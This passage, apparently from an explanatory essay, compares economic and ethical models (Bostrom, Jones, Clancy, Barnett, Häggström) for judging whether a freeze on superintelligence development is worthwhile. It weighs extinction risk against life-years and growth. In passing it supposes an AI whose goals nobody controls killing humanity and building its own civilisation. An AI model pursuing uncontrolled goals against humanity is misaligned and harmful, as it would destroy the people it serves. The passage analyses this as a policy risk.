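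Most people are also more cautious than someone who maximises expected years. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom represents this caution by valuing later years less than earlier ones, using a moderate figure from health economics. With that figure, a person would want about a 60 percent chance of success before gambling to double their lifespan. In the go/no-go choice with fixed lifespans, the same figure lowers the 97 percent limit to 93 percent and the 33 percent limit to 26 percent.

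An early freeze does badly in the more detailed versions of the model, which assume that safety research speeds up once developers have the dangerous system to study. In those versions, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on efficiency research puts the delay before the system is built, because MIRI fears that the system would be too dangerous even before deployment.

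Medical progress made without superintelligence reduces the harm of waiting. If other research were about to cut age-related decline by 90 percent, a 50-year wait would harm living people less than a ten-year wait does now. The exemption for applied research therefore makes a longer freeze easier to justify, as well as saving lives during it.

### Growth against survival

Bostrom's model is about years of life, but much of the cost table is lost output. How much risk people should accept for higher incomes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, describes this with a number γ. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them when γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2.

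In the first of his models, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. An average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Society should keep running the AI until that multiple reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10. With γ at 1, the multiple doesn't reach 10 until consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which the multiple already exceeds, so society should never start running the AI.

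Setting γ to 2 rather than 1 also puts a ceiling on how good consumption can make life. If a year of life today is worth 6 units, unlimited wealth would raise its value only to 7, so no amount of growth can justify a large risk of losing everything.

The benefit of longer life has no such limit. Jones also calculates the largest one-time extinction risk worth accepting to use AI that brings 10 percent growth, rather than never using it. He considers AI that leaves death rates unchanged and AI that halves them, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The last two columns show the results of the same equations for a twenty-year delay that removes all the risk.

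| γ | Never using AI, same death rate | Never using AI, death rate halved | Twenty-year delay, same death rate | Twenty-year delay, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 12 percent | 18 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 2.7 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 27 percent | 1.3 percent | 9 percent |

For someone with γ of 2 or 3 who expects AI to bring only wealth, a freeze that eliminates the risk is worthwhile even if that risk is only 2 or 3 percent. If they expect AI to halve the death rate as well, the break-even risk rises to about 10 percent, near the higher of the two medians in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Whether AI would greatly reduce mortality is therefore the most important factual question in the comparison for people who are already fairly well off. People on low incomes have more to gain from growth and could reasonably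 accept more risk.

Jones's equations give people who care about the distant future a stronger case for having AI eventually than for avoiding a twenty-year freeze. Suppose AI brings unlimited wealth and halves the death rate. When the alternative is never having AI, giving future generations more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent (with γ at 2), since those generations would live longer too. The acceptable risk is only about 10 percent when the alternative is a freeze that ends after twenty years, because later generations would still get the longer lives.

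Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the first model to include ordinary growth of 2 percent a year without AI, which makes the gamble less attractive. He also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the future counts heavily or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 percent. When extra consumption loses its value quickly, AI runs so briefly in the model that a slightly lower risk brings little benefit.

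### A pause in science as a comparison

Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, modeled a similar choice, in which society can pause all science for a year to delay engineered pandemics. The model compares the measured benefits of science with forecasts of disaster.

A year of science eventually raises incomes by about 0.25 percent, which is worth 0.125 percent of lifetime welfare. It also lengthens life enough to add another 0.26 percent. For a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild, a one-year pause in science spares both a year of extra danger, but the grandchild loses the combined 0.39 percent gain. The parent should want the pause only if the danger is above half of that, or roughly 0.2 percent a year. More detailed versions of this calculation give a threshold of 0.13 to 0.15 percent.

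In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters' answers implied extra deaths of 0.002 percent a year from engineered pandemics, and experts' answers implied 0.04 percent. Both are well below the level at which the risk would justify stopping science, so science should continue.

Including extinction in the model changes the conclusion, because the experts' implied extinction risk (0.023 percent a year) is about 140 times the superforecasters' (0.00016 percent). On the experts' figure, a pause is worthwhile if the long-run future is worth more than 95 to 470 years of the world's present welfare. On the superforecasters' figure, which Clancy leans toward, the future has to be worth 19,000 to 91,000 years. Someone who values it at a thousand years would therefore favor a pause in science only if they accepted the experts' figure.

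The model can't be applied to an AI freeze without changes. It assumes that the dangerous period ends when something like transformative AI arrives, and that a pause in academic science would not delay this, but an AI freeze would. If advanced AI would have ended the danger from pandemics, twenty more years of exposure would add 0.46 percentage points of extinction risk on the experts' figure, cancelling more than half of the gross reduction in the middle view. On the superforecasters' figure, those years would add only 0.003 points.

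### Counting people who don't yet exist

An impersonal view also counts the people who would exist only if humanity survived. Bostrom made the best-known argument from this view in 2003. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause lasts years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years, or 1 percent of that time. By the same arithmetic, a twenty-year freeze would only have to lower the risk by 0.000002 percentage points to make up for the delay.

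The argument doesn't depend on colonising space. About 130 million babies are born each year. Counting only the next century of births, at 73 years of life each, lowers the spillover break-even from 0.20 points to 0.05. Counting births over ten thousand years lowers it to 0.0007.

Counting future people also changes how long humanity should wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), waiting makes superintelligence safer but leaves humanity exposed to other threats that superintelligence could have helped prevent. The best time to deploy is when another year of safety work would reduce AI risk by no more than the risk from those other threats over that year. On the tournament experts' figures, other threats carry about 0.04 percentage points of extinction risk a year, so another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by more than that. In Bostrom's model of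 existing people, waiting has to lower the risk by roughly two percentage points a year, about fifty times as much, because people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime.

On the impersonal view, so much is at stake that almost all that matters is whether the freeze lowers the total risk. The sceptic's freeze raises the risk by 0.004 points, so counting future people should make the sceptic reject the freeze more firmly. The freeze might also never end. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, and thinks a strictly enforced worldwide agreement would be especially prone to it because development couldn't continue in any country. If most of the future's value depends on superintelligence, a 1 percent chance of a permanent ban is as bad as a percentage point of extinction risk, which outweighs the 0.7-point reduction in the middle view.

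Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) objects that an AI that killed humanity might go on to build a civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid could end all civilisation. Someone who wants to maximise welfare, whoever has it, would then need a reason to think the AIs' lives would be worth less than human ones. Barnett thinks advocates of delay seldom give one, and suspects that they really want to preserve the human species. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also challenges the use of Bostrom's 2003 argument to justify special rules for AI.

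Barnett's objection matters only if AI successors would preserve nearly all of the future's value. If k is the share they would preserve, the value of avoiding extinction is multiplied by 1 − k. Even if k were 99.9 percent, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still outweigh a delay of ten thousand years. Barnett does make a claim that strong, arguing that an AI civilisation could as easily be better than a human one as worse. Critics reply that people have some idea of what they value, and that an AI with different goals would probably not produce it. In MIRI's scenario, nobody manages to control the AI's goals, which gives particular reason to expect a low k.

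If k is close to 1, the comparison depends on the interests of people alive today, not those of distant generations. Barnett believes those interests favour speed unless the risk is high, since a delay would mean that many living people lose the chance of longer lives.

### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised readers who knew him for the 2003 argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that leaving the impersonal view for later work lets Bostrom disown any policy that people draw from the paper, even though its conclusions may still encourage AI companies to hurry. Häggström also objects that the model counts people's well-being rather than what they want. Many people want their grandchildren and humanity to go on after them, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe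 in exchange for a thousand years of life.

Other readers made the same point in an online discussion of the paper. One asked whether it would be right to kill 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. In the simple model, this is equivalent to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, but almost everyone would find the offer monstrous. Jones acknowledges the same feature in his own model, where a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival will think the chance of extinction is worse.

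Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament" of several ethical theories, and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. He also argued that real governments spend far more on present citizens than on people in the distant future. The paper weighs people's love for their grandchildren against their love for their parents, who would benefit from faster AI development.

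A small concern for future generations noticeably lengthens the recommended delay in the model. If people would give up 10 percent of their expected lifespan for their sake, and 1,400 years of life were on offer, they would accept more than four years of extra delay even if it did not make them any safer.

Several readers said the paper gives too little attention to other routes to long life, such as better medicine or preserving the brains of the dead for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on these would justify a longer wait. Others feared that only the rich would get the extra centuries, or that AI could leave people enslaved or tortured, which the model leaves out because death is its worst outcome. Either possibility would lower the acceptable risk.

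Häggström's most practical demand is that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The same demand applies to a freeze, which would deny some dying people a treatment they might have chosen to gamble on. But unlike extinction, a freeze can end if voters regret it.

### Where facts decide and where values do

The next table combines four ways of judging a freeze with the three estimates of what it would achieve. It uses the spillover case and, for the third row, the realistic number of deaths during the freeze.

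| Basis of comparison | Pessimist (27.5 points) | Middle (0.7 points) | Sceptic (−0.004 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, life-years only | Freeze | Freeze | No freeze |
| Living people, life-years and output | Freeze | No freeze | No freeze |
| Living people, if AI would bring 1,400 years | Freeze | No freeze | No freeze |
| All future people | Freeze | Freeze | No freeze |

Neither the pessimist's answer nor the sceptic's changes from row to row. On the pessimist's assumptions, even when people stand to gain 1,400 years of life, a freeze raises a living person's chance of getting those years from 5 percent to about 28 percent, after allowing for those who die waiting. Yudkowsky and LeCun could agree completely about ethics and still disagree about the freeze, because their dispute is about how AI will behave.

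In the middle column, the verdict depends on the row. The first and fourth rows give the same verdict, although philosophers argue most about the choice between them. The verdict is reversed in the second row because of a value judgement about how much lost income matters compared with lost life, and in the third because of a prediction about medicine.

A few disagreements are hard to classify as factual or moral. People's behaviour gives evidence about γ, but using γ to weigh a poor family's income against a rich family's safety is a moral choice. Whether AI successors would be conscious is a question of fact that nobody knows how to test.

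Small changes in the evidence can also alter the middle column. If the probability of extinction without a freeze is 10 percent instead of 5, the net reduction rises to 1.5 points and the second row favours the freeze. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the freeze becomes permanent, the fourth row still favours it, but by only half a point.
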